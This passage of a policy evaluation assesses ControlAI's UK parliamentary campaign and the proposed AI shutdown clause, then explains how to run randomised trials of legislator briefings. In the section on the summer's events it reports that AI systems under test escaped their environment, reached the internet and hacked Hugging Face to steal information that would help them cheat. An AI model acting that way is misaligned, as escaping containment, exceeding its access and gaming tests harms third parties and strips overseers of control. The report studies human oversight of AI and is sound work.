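ControlAI does well if the count includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, since the People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, and about 200,000 members of the public wrote to their MPs. ControlAI seems to have recruited MPs at an ordinary pace for a successful campaign,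 but with very few staff and on a strange subject.

The remaining campaigns are hard to compare with it. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counted members of parliamentary groups it had supported over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organised MPs inside one party.

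The ratings in the comparison are also debatable. lgonza rates the commitment ControlAI asks for as "high", and the authors' example of that level is publicly backing specific legislation. Zero Hour's supporters do that, but ControlAI's statement does not mention any legislation. The authors also credit ControlAI for working on a new issue, with no existing law or parliamentary consensus to build on. The newness probably made meetings harder to get, but it may have made signing easier because the parties had not yet taken sides.

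All eight comparators are well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so they set a demanding standard for ControlAI's speed. But the comparison doesn't show how often signatures lead to laws. The Big Ask gathered 412 signatures, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Other campaigns may have gathered hundreds of signatures, achieved nothing and been forgotten. To estimate the chance of success, an evaluator would need a list that includes the failures, such as every early day motion signed by more than 100 MPs over ten years, and check how many of the proposals became law.

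### The last-resort powers clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules on how operators of essential services protect their computer systems, and extends them to data centres. On 18 March 2026 Sobel and other MPs tabled new clause 12, which would allow the government to create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) contains the full text and lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

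The Secretary of State could use the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had compromised, or helped to compromise, an important computer system and that this had created a catastrophic risk. The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have to report any use of the powers to Parliament within seven days, and operators could ask the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation.

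The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI systems that escape human oversight. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that this wording could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. That overstates its role, because the wording appears only in a list of subjects for the report to cover, and no power depends on it.

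The campaign very probably influenced this text. ControlAI says it worked with Sobel on it, lgonza reports that Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and Computer Weekly named the group as a backer. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April cannot have prompted the clause, because Sobel had already tabled it.

It is less clear whether Sobel would have proposed something similar without ControlAI. He has a degree in information systems and may already have wanted such a power. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that PauseAI UK, another group that campaigns on AI risk, had submitted written evidence on the same bill in February. Dated drafts and emails between Sobel's office and ControlAI would help settle the question. Even if Sobel needed no persuading, the campaign may have given him the time and drafting skill that a backbench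 MP often lacks. That would be a contribution to the text, but it would not show that briefings change minds.

Outside groups often help MPs in this way. In the same Commons debate on the bill, Graeme Downie thanked the Campaign for Secure Technology for preparing his speech and his two amendments on foreign-made communications modules. An amendment therefore shows that a campaign has the help of at least one MP, which is much easier to get than majority support.

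### The minister's reply

Sobel had already argued for the clause on 2 June. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he suggested that most people would be surprised to learn that the government had no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre. The Commons considered the clause itself on 16 June. Sobel cited Mythos and a ransomware attack that had disrupted more than 11,000 NHS appointments, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. He then said he would not push the clause to a vote but hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, two Labour MPs who had not co-sponsored the clause, spoke in favour of it.

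The minister, Kanishka Narayan, recognised their concerns but did not accept the clause. He said the bill already let the Secretary of State give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised system, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. An order could, for example, require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Narayan invited the MPs to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risks.

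ControlAI cannot take credit for that power, because Narayan had already discussed it with the opposition in committee in February, before Sobel tabled the clause. The clause probably did lead the minister to state that the power can apply to an AI model, which has some value because courts occasionally consult ministers' statements when a law is ambiguous. But the bill did not gain the new parts of Sobel's proposal, which were the shutdown equipment, the emergency exercises and the six-monthly reports.

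Three other proposals did go to a vote that day. One, which would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The other two concerned a register of hostile foreign powers and sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. The Commons then passed the bill.

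Sobel's decision not to force a vote was probably good tactics, because the government would almost certainly have won and a backbencher who avoids a pointless defeat keeps the minister's goodwill. But a vote would have shown evaluators how many of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement would support a specific measure against the government's wishes, and whether they did so more often than similar MPs who had not signed.

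The campaign had also spent most of its effort on people without the power to accept the clause. In practice, ministers decide which changes to a government bill succeed, but ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers and peers. lgonza counted 314 meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025 involving ministers at the department responsible for the bill. Industry participants outnumbered others by nearly nine to one, and none of the meetings was with ControlAI. The records don't include what anyone asked for, but they suggest that the campaign had yet to reach the ministers who make the decision.

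### The House of Lords and the summer's events

The bill reached the Lords on 17 June. Peers held their general debate on 14 July and examined the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. It was still in committee on 8 September, so neither the bill nor any version of Sobel's clause had become law. Narayan wrote to MPs on 14 July to follow up on questions from the Commons debate. Parliament's description of the letter lists its subjects as the food industry and communications modules, and does not mention AI emergencies.

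Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates, so that it would cover AI companies more directly (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). They described this as a probing amendment, meant to get an explanation from the minister. Grand Committee does not hold votes, so an amendment the government opposes cannot succeed there. Counting such amendments as results of the campaign would require evidence that it influenced the peers who proposed them.

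The government had meanwhile proposed a new power, set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). It would let the Secretary of State order certain organisations to disable or stop using a supplier's goods or services if these could threaten national security. The four clauses that set up the power do not mention AI, and they look much more like a response to MPs who had complained about Chinese components. ControlAI could still present the power as a partial victory, since an AI model is presumably a service, but Downie and the Campaign for Secure Technology would have a better claim. Even they would need to show that the government was not already planning the change.

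Several events that summer could also have increased support for Sobel's clause. In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to steal information that would help them cheat. In The House, Sobel used the incident to argue for the shutdown power, urged the Lords to take up his clause, and said he would table a bill in September to prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK. Andy Burnham had become prime minister and given the AI minister a place at the Cabinet table. If the government adopted a shutdown power, the incident and the new Cabinet would be strong rival explanations.

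The campaign might still have affected how politicians responded. A lawmaker who had heard about loss of control in a briefing may have understood the incident sooner, or already had a remedy in mind. Researchers could look for this by listing the MPs who first called for controls on advanced AI after July and checking how many had attended a ControlAI briefing before then. If 12% of all MPs had attended one, but 40% of these new supporters had, the briefings may have prepared them to act. This would be weak evidence, because MPs who accept briefings are also more likely to follow AI news. If the figure for new supporters were also 12%, the comparison would give no sign that the briefings had mattered.

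### The case for awareness first

ControlAI would object that it is too early to judge the campaign by changes in the law. Andrea argues that preventing superintelligence will require money, diplomatic effort and sustained attention, and that countries will not commit these unless their leaders and citizens understand the danger. In this plan, that understanding must come first, followed by national bans and then an international agreement. The argument is reasonable, especially for a measure as demanding as a ban, because officials rarely act on a problem they have never heard of.

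However, even if awareness is necessary, the campaign may not produce enough of it, or the right kind. An incident might make politicians aware much faster than meetings do. Politicians might also understand the risk and still decide that a ban would cost too much.

Andrea wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn the UK campaign's momentum into concrete policy change, which gives a date by which to judge it. As a rough comparison, the government announced a climate change bill eighteen months after The Big Ask launched, while MPs debated a clause that its sponsor did not put to a vote eighteen months after ControlAI began. The Big Ask had far more staff and a public that already accepted the problem, so ControlAI's slower progress does not show that its approach is failing, but its results so far do not show that signatures lead to laws either.

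The strongest later evidence of the campaign's influence would be a law with a provision that ministers were unlikely to think of themselves, such as compulsory shutdown exercises at data centres, and records tracing that provision to the campaign's draft. A vote in which signatories defied their party leaders to support binding AI regulation, while otherwise similar colleagues did not, would also be evidence. If Parliament passed a law soon after another serious AI incident, and MPs who had never met ControlAI supported it just as strongly as those who had, the incident would better explain the law.

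## Designing a trial of AI briefings

ControlAI tried to reach every lawmaker, so it had no comparison group to show how many MPs would have backed a shutdown power without its meetings. A new programme can avoid this problem. For example, a nonprofit that wants a US state legislature to require audits of advanced AI models might have enough staff to brief 200 legislative offices in a year, 100 before the spring votes and 100 after. If it picks the first 100 by lottery, the other 100 will show roughly what the first 100 would have done without a briefing.

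The closest working model comes from work with veterans' bills. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes trials in an unnamed state legislature, which Zelizer ran while interning for its Veterans Caucus, an informal group of members interested in veterans' policy. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer drew four bills at random from a list of 16 and explained them in a one-to-one meeting. Legislators also got a short printed report on each bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost.

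### Naming the decisions in advance

Before the first briefing, the nonprofit should write down which decisions it will track, what counts as support, when tracking will end, and which outcome is the main one, then file a dated copy with a public registry. Otherwise it will be tempted to look through dozens of votes afterwards and report only the ones that went well. If the briefings have no effect and the nonprofit checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

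*The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel close to members of the public, shows what a trial can register. The researchers registered their hypotheses, the size of each group and the smallest effect they wanted to be able to detect. They labelled all other analyses as exploratory and listed where they departed from the plan.

Nobody knows in December which bills legislators will introduce in February, so the plan may have to give a rule for choosing bills instead of a list. It could cover every bill introduced by 1 March that puts duties on developers of the most capable models. That rule may cover very few bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states that year, but notes a turn towards narrow rules for specific products and uses.

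The plan also needs to state whether the briefings on each bill are expected to raise or lower support. One of Zelizer's 16 bills turned out to have a serious drafting error, so the briefings on it were critical and were expected to reduce support. If an AI group briefs for a strong audit bill and against a weak one, but counts every signature as a gain, the fall in signatures on the weak bill could cancel out the rise on the strong one.

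The main outcome has to be something on which members differ. Only six of the 16 veterans' bills reached the floor, and only one of those had any votes against it, so Zelizer mainly measured co-sponsorship. The nonprofit could name the floor vote on the audit bill as its decision outcome and co-sponsorship as an intermediate outcome, in case the vote is unanimous or never happens.

A lottery among members cannot show whether the programme caused a bill to pass. To test that, the group would have to randomise bills, which it cannot do with only one audit bill. In another of Zelizer's trials, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members drew bills at random for extra discussion, so the bills' outcomes could be compared.

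### The log, the lottery and the records

The nonprofit should log every contact with every office, including offices in the comparison group, because an aide on the waiting list may call with a question. Each entry should record the date, the people present, the bills discussed and any documents sent. The plan should also define what counts as a briefing. Zelizer briefed one legislator by phone during a drive to the capitol, and briefed another legislator's assistant when the legislator couldn't make the meeting.

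Before randomizing, the group removes any office it must brief whatever happens. It then pairs the remaining offices by party, committee and past votes on technology bills, and tosses a coin within each pair to decide which office gets the briefing. Someone outside the briefing team should do the randomizing from a fixed list. Otherwise a scheduler with a free slot may well give it to a friendly office in the control group.

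Votes, co-sponsor lists, amendments and hearing transcripts exist for both groups, so no office drops out of the data. Some of these records take judgement to code, such as an amendment that makes audits less frequent but applies them to more companies. Two people who don't know which offices had a briefing should code each record separately, with names removed, and the researchers should report how often they agreed. The blinding is never complete, because coders will sometimes recognise a well-known sponsor or a phrase from the briefing.

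### The effect of offering a briefing and the effect of attending one

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to be briefed and everyone not assigned, whether or not the briefing took place:

intention-to-treat effect = (average outcome, assigned) − (average outcome, not assigned)

Suppose 70 of the 100 assigned offices attend, and 10 of the 100 comparison offices also attend, perhaps because a colleague brings them along. In the spring, 22 of the assigned offices and 16 of the comparison offices support the audit bill. The intention-to-treat effect is 22% − 16%, or 6 percentage points.

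Comparing the offices that attended with those that did not would lose the benefit of the lottery, because the 30 offices that declined the invitation are probably less interested in AI, or more hostile to regulation, than the 70 that accepted.

The effect on attenders is the effect on those who were briefed because they were assigned to be. To get it, the evaluator divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in attendance:

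effect on attenders = 6 points / (70% − 10%) = 10 points

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, sets out two assumptions behind the division. The first is that the assignment changes outcomes only through the briefing. If the invitation had a fact sheet attached, and the fact sheet alone won over two offices that never came, only 4 of the 6 points would come from the briefing, and the effect on attenders would be 6.7 points. An invitation with only a date and a topic avoids most of this problem. The second assumption is that no office does the opposite of its assignment. An office would violate it if its chair refuses anyone who asks for a meeting but would have come uninvited on a colleague's recommendation.

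A funder deciding whether to pay for the same programme in another state needs the intention-to-treat effect, since some offices there will also decline invitations. The effect on attenders is better for judging the briefing itself, but it doesn't measure how the offices that declined would have reacted.

Dividing also widens the uncertainty. With 100 offices in each group, the 95% range around the 6-point effect runs from about −5 to 17 points, and the range for attenders runs from about −8 to 28. Both ranges include zero, so the nonprofit could not rule out that its briefings had no effect.

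A group can offer the comparison offices a briefing on something unrelated, such as cybersecurity for small towns, and then compare those who attend one briefing with those who attend the other. EGAP describes a study that used this method with automated phone calls. Some calls encouraged people to vote and others encouraged them to recycle, and the researchers compared only those who picked up. The method assumes that the same people would accept either call, an assumption that is less safe when an invitation names its topic.

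### How many offices a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. If *p*₁ is the rate of support without a briefing and *p*₂ the rate with one, the number of offices needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise in support from 10% to 15%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. The UK House of Commons has 650 members, too few to fill even one of the two groups.

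A trial needs far fewer people to detect a larger effect. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 201 per group for a rise from 10% to 20% and 64 for a rise from 10% to 30%. With 100 offices in each group, the nonprofit could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 25%. A half-hour briefing on AI audits seems very unlikely to produce an increase that large.

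If the true rise is 5 points, the nonprofit's trial would have about a one in five chance of detecting it, so a result of "no significant effect" would mean very little. A significant result would overstate the effect, because the measured difference would have to be about 9 points or more to pass the threshold, nearly twice the true rise. Small trials therefore tend to exaggerate effects when researchers report only the significant results.

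If some offices refuse the briefing, the trial needs even more offices. Suppose the briefing raises support by 5 points among those who attend, and attendance is 60 points higher in the invited group than in the control group. Support across the two full groups then differs by 3 points. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,770 offices per group.

If members' earlier votes on technology bills explain 40% of the variation in support, adjusting for those votes cuts the number of offices needed per group by about 40%, from 680 to about 410. Several organisations could also run the same trial in different states, with a separate lottery in each, and pool the results. At 200 offices per legislature, seven legislatures would be enough to detect the 5-point effect if everyone attended.

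### Randomising pairs of legislator and bill

Another way to get more data from the same offices is to randomise which bills each one is briefed on. Zelizer's study had 76 legislators and 16 bills, which made 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. Each legislator was briefed on four bills, so 304 pairs had a briefing and 912 did not. Each legislator was in both groups, on different bills.

In the nonprofit's legislature, 200 offices and ten AI bills would make 2,000 office-bill pairs. If each office were briefed on five bills drawn at random, the briefed and unbriefed groups would each have 1,000 pairs, more than the 680 needed to detect a 5-point effect.

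Those 2,000 pairs do not always carry as much information as 2,000 separate people would. Some members co-sponsor almost anything, and ten signatures from one of them reveal much less than one signature each from ten members. If the nonprofit drew whole offices and briefed each on all ten bills, it would have to allow for this with the design effect, for which Helfrich, in *Pre-Analysis Plans and RCT Design*, gives the formula:

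design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of observations per person and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the same person's observations are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten bills per person and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 2,000 observations would give as much information as about 540 independent ones, or 270 in each group.

Drawing bills separately within each office largely removes this problem, because a member's general willingness to sign affects briefed and unbriefed bills equally. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that an analysis should correct for clustering only if the sampling or the random assignment was done by group, even where the correction would change the result. Zelizer's first trial drew bills independently for each legislator and needed no correction. A second trial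 the next year first assigned each legislator a caucus staffer, an outside advocate or no briefing, and only then drew the bills. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) therefore clustered its observations by legislator.

In that second trial, two bills that were popular anyway also happened to go disproportionately to the staffer's group. The raw gap in support was about 10 points, but it shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for which bills each group had heard about. A lottery that sends every bill to the same number of offices would prevent this imbalance.

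A more serious limit for AI risk is that the method assumes a briefing on one bill does not change a member's position on the others. This is plausible for two veterans' bills on, say, scholarships and income tax. But a member who learns that a model can help someone make a pathogen may become keener on audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The unbriefed bills would then gain support too, and the trial would understate the effect. Pairs therefore work best for testing whether explaining a particular bill wins support for it, and are a poor test of whether general education about AI risk changes votes.

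Many legislatures also have too few relevant bills for a trial. According to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026), Missouri's legislature had 26 AI bills before it in early January, Florida's had 14 and Ohio's had five. Bills on catastrophic risk would be at most a small part of those.

### When briefings spread

Interference occurs when briefing one person changes the behaviour of others, including people in the comparison group. Legislators talk to their colleagues, share aides and follow party leaders. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, calls legislatures "groups of interdependent decision-makers".

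Without the programme, support for the audit bill might be 10% in both groups. If the briefings raise it to 20% among the offices that receive them, and those offices persuade enough colleagues to raise it to 16% in the comparison group, the trial would show an effect of 4 points, although the programme had raised support by 10 points in one group and 6 in the other. Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If a party leader notices the new co-sponsors and tells everyone else not to support the bill, support in the comparison group falls below the 10% it would have been without the programme.

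An evaluator who knows which people influence each other can measure how a briefing affects those who didn't receive it. Most of the legislators in Zelizer's trials shared office suites, and the second trial assigned briefings by lottery so that no two people in the same suite were briefed on the same bill. This left more members who weren't briefed on a bill but had an officemate who was. Comparing them with members in suites where nobody was briefed on that bill gave an estimate of the second-hand effect.

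The map must be right, though. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2017) withdrew an earlier finding that information had spread among legislators in New Mexico. Because of a coding error, the original analysis had treated every legislator as equally close to every other in ideology. After the correction, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether information had spread.

A simpler approach is to assign groups of people who talk to each other, so that information from the briefings spreads mostly within the briefed group. The nonprofit could randomly assign whole committees or whole delegations (all the members from one city or region). Offices that share an aide should always get the same assignment. Many legislators sit on several committees, so a plan that assigns by committee has to count each legislator under only one, perhaps the one most likely to handle AI bills.

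Randomising whole committees greatly reduces statistical power. If 200 offices fall into 20 committees of ten, and the correlation within committees (*ρ*) is only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the trial has the information of about 105 independent offices. The smallest rise it could reliably detect from 10% would be to about 31%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the usual calculations become unreliable with only 20 committees. Randomising by committee also doesn't stop a party leader from influencing members in both arms of the trial. Only randomising whole legislatures would mostly solve that problem, and few organisations can brief enough of them.

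A two-stage lottery can measure how much a briefing's effects spread within committees. The first stage selects the committees that will have briefings, and the second selects half the members of each to attend. The difference in outcomes between the unbriefed members of these committees, whose colleagues attended, and the members of committees without briefings is an estimate of the second-hand effect.

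### Programmes that cannot use a lottery

Sometimes the funder has already chosen the offices, or the programme is half finished. The evaluator then has to find a comparison group, and each way of doing so needs an assumption that a lottery would have made unnecessary.

In a staggered rollout, every office gets a briefing, but at different times. For example, offices briefed in March can be compared with offices that are due a briefing in June, until June comes. If a lottery set the order, this is a randomised trial with a waiting list. Otherwise, the evaluator has to assume that the order was unrelated to how the offices' positions would have changed without the briefings. That assumption fails when staff start with the most responsive offices, or brief a committee early because it is about to vote.

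Some analyses also produce misleading results in the later stages because they compare the June offices, once briefed, with the March offices. Suppose a briefing raises support by 5 points after three months and by 15 points after six, as members talk it over. Between June and September, the June offices gain their first 5 points while the March offices gain another 10, so the June briefings would appear to have reduced support by 5 points. Using only offices that have not yet had a briefing as the comparison avoids this error.

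Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among unbriefed offices from the change among briefed ones, as in the earlier example of the hospital break-in. The two groups can start at different levels, but the evaluator has to assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the briefings. Offices that accept a briefing because they are already becoming more supportive of regulation violate that assumption. Plotting both groups over several earlier sessions helps, since lines that were already diverging would suggest the assumption is wrong.

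Zelizer used similar reasoning in the background evidence. After the legislature abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member co-sponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Co-sponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way, which counts against the explanation that members had become less willing to co-sponsor bills in general. But the veterans' bills of that session may also have been less appealing than earlier ones.

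A matched comparison pairs each briefed office with an unbriefed one that has the same party, committee, type of district and voting record. This assumes that no unmatched factor affects both whether an office accepts a briefing and how its member votes. An aide with a computer science degree could easily affect both, and would not appear in any public record. One check is to compare the matched offices on something that the briefing could not have changed and the matching did not use, such as the number of technology bills they co-sponsored the year before. If the briefed offices had already co-sponsored more, the match has failed, but a hidden difference may remain even if they had not.

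### Wasted access and withheld warnings

Practitioners object that a lottery wastes access. If the chair of the technology committee decides whether the audit bill gets a hearing, it would be foolish to leave a meeting with the chair to chance.

Researchers leave powerful members, such as party leaders, out of the trial. Zelizer excluded party leaders, the caucus chair and the chair's officemate, partly because they knew too much about the study. In another of the trials that Camp and colleagues report, the lobbyist had to contact a handful of party leaders in any case, so they were not randomly assigned. The nonprofit can brief the chair on the first day and randomise the rest, but its trial will then measure only the effect on ordinary members. If the programme works mainly through three or four powerful people, the trial will miss most of the programme's effect, and the evaluator will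 have to trace those cases individually.

Offices that matter more but are not essential can have a higher chance of an early briefing. The nonprofit might give members of the technology committee an 80% chance and everyone else 40%, and then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances.

The moral objection is harder to answer. People who think advanced AI could kill large numbers of people may feel it is wrong to withhold a warning from a legislator for the sake of a study. Scott and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they sent research summaries to state legislators during the pandemic. They put only a quarter of the legislators in the comparison group because it "seemed unethical" to withhold information from more than the statistics required. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that statistical power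 is highest when the two groups are equal in size. A three-to-one split needs about a third more people in total for the same precision. Scott and colleagues had some 4,000 legislators, enough to use an uneven split, but a group with 200 offices probably can't.

The nonprofit in this example withholds very little by using a lottery. It can brief only 100 offices before the spring votes, so another 100 will miss out however it chooses, and the lottery only decides which ones. Those offices go on a waiting list and get their briefing in the summer. In the meantime, the group can publish its material and answer any office that asks. The comparison legislators in Zelizer's study could also get the same information elsewhere in the legislature.

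A waiting list limits what the trial can find, because no comparison group remains once every office has had a briefing. The trial would therefore miss an idea that takes two years to influence a law. A longer wait would help, but is harder to justify. If a group could reach all 200 offices before an urgent vote, and had good reason to think its briefings worked, it should brief them all and accept weaker evidence. Groups often lack such a reason, because few programmes have tested whether their briefings help or backfire.

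Zelizer also considered harm to the public, since a trial that changes a law affects people who never took part. The veterans' trials were unlikely to change the law, because they dealt with broadly supported bills and repackaged information that legislators could already get. An AI safety group that aims to change the law cannot say the same, but it can at least follow Zelizer's rule that such trials need the approval and participation of legislators. Leaders of both parties and the bills' sponsors approved the veterans' trials, but the legislators who received the briefings did not know that anyone would study their public records afterwards. If an advocacy group also left legislators unaware of this and its study became public, fewer offices might be willing to meet it.

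## What randomised trials with officials have found

Several research teams have run trials that measured officials' decisions, including signatures on bills, the text of new bills and policies in use, rather than only clicks and social media posts. These trials concern veterans' benefits, college funding, child welfare and tax collection. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment on AI measured only clicks and webinar attendance, so estimates of how an AI briefing affects decisions have to rely largely on analogy with other fields. Results in those fields vary a great deal with who gave the briefing and what it asked officials to do.

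### Co-sponsors for veterans' bills

The one-to-one staff briefings on veterans' bills won some support for those bills. Zelizer reports that legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills covered in their own meetings and 8.1% of the other bills, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% range 1.1 to 9.6). Adjusting for differences between legislators and between bills lowers the estimate to 5.0 points. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018), the journal version of the study, describes the result as a 60% increase.

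Each bill came up in about 19 meetings, so the briefings produced roughly one additional co-sponsor per bill, or about 16 additional signatures from 76 meetings. Applying the result to AI bills gives different estimates depending on whether the effect is treated as a 60% increase or a 5-percentage-point increase. If 2% of members would co-sponsor an audit bill anyway, the first would raise the figure to 3.2% and the second to 7%. The trial gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

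The staffer worked in unusually good conditions. All 76 legislators accepted a meeting. The state had 579 registered lobbyists representing 737 groups, but none of them worked for veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' issues. In the meetings, the staffer explained that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

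Zelizer argues that the briefings taught legislators something beyond the fact that the bills existed. Everyone presumably hears about a bill that reaches the floor, so a reminder should matter only for bills that don't. The effect was 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor and 5.2 points for the rest. But the uncertainty around that difference is about 8 points in either direction, so reminders could still explain much of the effect.

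The bill with the drafting error is better evidence that the content mattered. Among legislators who weren't briefed on it, 78% co-sponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those who were briefed. However, Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, and neither gap is quite statistically significant on the usual two-sided test. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have voted against the bill because of a fault it no longer had. Similarly, if an AI group briefs officials on a flawed draft definition, they may still hold the flaw against the bill after the definition has changed.

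The briefings mainly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by the share of the same sponsor's other bills that each legislator co-sponsored. Where that share was close to zero, a briefing made little difference. Where it was average, at 17%, legislators were about twice as likely to sign after a briefing (10.7% versus 5.1%), and the gap widened as the share rose. Zelizer suggests that people sign once their enthusiasm passes some threshold, so a small increase changes the decision only for those already near it. This pattern is less certain than the main result because it was statistically significant only when Zelizer measured the share during the same session as the trial, when the briefings could have affected it.

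Zelizer concluded from the comparison of office suites that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. Being briefed and having a briefed officemate together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### The same briefing from an advocate

In the second year's trial, the caucus staffer and a citizen advocate presented the same material to legislators. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on a public access television show. Camp and colleagues count him as a lobbyist, though not a highly paid one. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

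| | Share of bills supported | Adjusted effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 16.3% | | |
| Advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points | −2.1 to 10.1 |

The abstract states that the information "is influential when provided by a legislative staffer". The raw figures suggest this, but after correction for the uneven draw of bills, the effect is 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. The trial also does not establish that the staffer had a larger effect than the advocate. The adjusted gap between them is 5.2 points, with a range of about −2 to 13.

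The first year's trial strengthens the case for the staffer. Weighting each year's estimate by its precision gives an average effect of about 4.8 points, with a range from about 2 to 8. However, both results depend on one staffer. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes holding the first year's meetings personally, and Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part in both trials. The comparison is therefore between one political scientist, who had designed the research, and one campaigner, and they differed in more than their jobs. A trial with ten staffers and ten advocates would be a much better test of whether legislators trust staff more.

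Camp and colleagues ran three more trials in a northern state with a well-staffed, year-round legislature. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked legislators to tweet their support for two budget items, one for student aid and one for building grants. Each legislator also got a one-page research sheet on one of the items, chosen at random. In 2016, legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items they had a sheet on and 2.9% of the items they didn't. The figures for 2017 were 2.4% and 3.4%. Sending a legislator the sheet on the same item in both years didn't increase support either. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges sent about half the legislators an email with economic forecasts and a request to tweet. No legislator in either group tweeted.

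The first two trials make large effects unlikely. According to the adjusted estimates, the sheets probably raised support by no more than 1.3 points in 2016 and 2.4 points in 2017. But so few legislators tweeted without the sheets that a 60% increase would have been only about 2 points, which the 2017 trial could have missed. The 2018 trial tested very little because no one performed the act it measured, so it couldn't show whether the email was persuasive.

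Email is also a weaker treatment than a meeting, and some of the messages probably went unread, though this cannot explain the result for the advocate, who met legislators face to face. Camp and colleagues point out that all four interventions came after the sponsors had largely settled the text. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when an office is drafting a bill or a committee is amending it. The northern trials also left out party leaders and, in 2018, the holders of key committee posts, whom lobbyists most want to reach.

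### Dinners, phone calls and district polls

Some lobbying does change positions. Camp and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Grose and colleagues, in which lobbying legislators' staff on an education budget item raised the legislators' public support for it by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner. Lobbying in the capitol building had no such effect. A dinner gives the lobbyist more time, a more attentive listener and perhaps some goodwill, and any of these could explain the difference. The ITI Institute's trip to Austin for congressional aides resembled the dinner more than it did an office briefing. AI safety groups that rely on half-hour office meetings may be using the less effective setting, though gift rules would stop many of them from taking staff to dinner.

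Constituents may also influence legislators more than organisations do. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 trial by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent randomly chosen legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators then voted more closely in line with local opinion than their colleagues did. Coppock's corrected reanalysis of the experiment could not show whether the survey results also influenced legislators who had not received them, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the spread that Zelizer found between officemates.

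New Mexico's result concerns votes, so it is more direct evidence about decisions than a count of co-sponsors. But district polling is not education about risk. A legislator who learns that 70% of local voters want AI audits may vote for them without learning anything more about AI. If a programme includes both a poll and a technical briefing, evaluators should test them separately, or they may credit the briefing with the poll's effect.

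### From co-sponsors to laws

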